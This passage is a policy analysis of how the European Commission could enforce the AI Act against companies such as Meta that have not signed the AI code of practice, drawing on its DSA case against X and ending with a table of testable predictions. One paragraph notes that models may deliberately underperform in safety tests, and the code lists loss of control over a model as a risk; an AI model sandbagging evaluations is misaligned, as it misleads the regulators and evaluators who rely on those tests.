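The case against X suggests a third argument:

1. X left the disinformation code in 2023.
2. The Commission still fined X in 2025, for breaking duties in the DSA that apply to all very large platforms.
3. The AI Act likewise applies to companies that have not signed the AI code.
4. The Commission can therefore fine a company such as Meta under the AI Act without relying on the code.

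This is legally correct, but such a case would not necessarily be easy. Some of the Act's rules support it and others count against it.

A company that has not signed the AI code must justify its own measures. This rule helps the Commission, which can fine the company merely for ignoring a formal request for information or giving a misleading answer.

But the rule also gives the company a defence. Meta could argue that its own tests are as good as those run by the signatories' outside evaluators. A weak explanation alone would not justify a fine, because the Commission would still have to show that the company had intentionally or negligently broken a specific duty. That could take years, since experts disagree about how to test a model.

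In its case against X, the Commission first finished the parts it could check most directly. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, its first fine will probably be for a missing document or an unanswered question. Its early requests fit this prediction. In August 2026 it asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv reports that the office had contacted companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

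Signing may affect the size of a fine, but the Commission's guidelines mention a possible reduction only for commitments "implemented in line with" the code. A company that signed but did nothing could therefore expect no reduction. A company that never signed could not claim this reduction either, so it might pay more than a signatory for the same breach. The Commission has not said how much more, and an unspecified reduction is unlikely to persuade a company as large as Meta to sign.

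The small number of providers makes supervision easier in one respect, because officials can get to know each company well. It also makes each case more consequential, because a fine or a recall could affect thousands of businesses that build on the model, and because most of the providers are American. The number of providers may also grow. The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

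How quickly the Commission acts may matter more than the size of the fine. It took 718 days from opening its case against X to fining the company. If it had opened a case under the AI Act on the first day of its new powers and worked at the same pace, the fine would come in July 2028, when the model would probably be several generations old. But the Act also lets the Commission demand safety measures or a recall, so it would not have to rely on a fine to deal with a dangerous model.

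### Where the comparison is weak

There are few platform precedents. Twitter is the only large platform to have left the disinformation code, and the only company the Commission has fined after it left. The cuts of January 2025 covered 11 services, but these belonged to four companies that acted at the same time and could watch each other. Twitter's departure is also unusual because Elon Musk had bought the company, and a different owner might have stayed.

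Most disinformation is lawful, so freedom of expression limits what the Commission can demand of a platform. The Commission should find it easier to defend strict demands on model safety, because hardly anyone claims a right to a model that helps people build biological weapons. However, the AI code's safety chapter requires companies to consider four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last includes influencing large populations through persuasion or deception, which could raise some of the same questions about lawful speech.

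The evidence for judging a company's precautions also differs between platforms and AI models. Researchers can measure how many popular posts on a platform are misleading, because there are millions of them. The worst harms from AI models are supposed to be rare or never happen, so a year without a disaster is little evidence that a company's precautions are good enough. Evaluators can, however, test a model before its release, which is impossible with posts that users have not yet written. Models may deliberately underperform in these tests, and the safety chapter asks companies to guard against this.

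Signatories wrote the disinformation code themselves, while 13 independent experts led the drafting of the AI code and received more than 1,600 written submissions. Companies might therefore feel less attached to the AI code and leave it more readily. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry also did much to shape the AI code, and that the text gives providers considerable discretion. The rules on external testing became weaker between the first draft and the final text, which is consistent with this finding. Companies that obtained such changes have less reason to leave.

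### Evidence that would test the predictions

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories will leave the AI code or narrow their promises | A large company leaves the safety chapter or declines an updated text, or companies weaken the risk tiers in their Frameworks | Large companies sign an updated text after the Commission has fined a signatory, and keep their risk tiers as strict as before |
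| Yearly audits would give clear results only on precise measures and would drive companies away | In trial audits, auditors agree about reporting deadlines but not about acceptable risk, and companies name audits as a reason for leaving | Auditors of different companies apply similar tests to acceptable risk and reject some companies' criteria, and the companies stay |
| The Commission can fine a company outside the code, most easily for breaking a simple duty | The first fine on a non-signatory is for missing documents or unanswered requests | A non-signatory ignores formal requests for years without a penalty, or the first fine is for failing to reduce systemic risk |

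The first audits under the disinformation code will give some early evidence on the second prediction, since they cover both precise commitments on reporting and vague ones on media literacy. If auditors assess the vague commitments consistently, the case for auditing AI companies' risk decisions will look stronger.

A single departure from the AI code would need careful interpretation. A company might leave because it feared enforcement, had stopped offering models in the EU, or had developed a safety method that did not fit the chapter. The gap analysis it then sent to the AI Office would help distinguish these explanations by showing which of the chapter's measures the company had stopped following.
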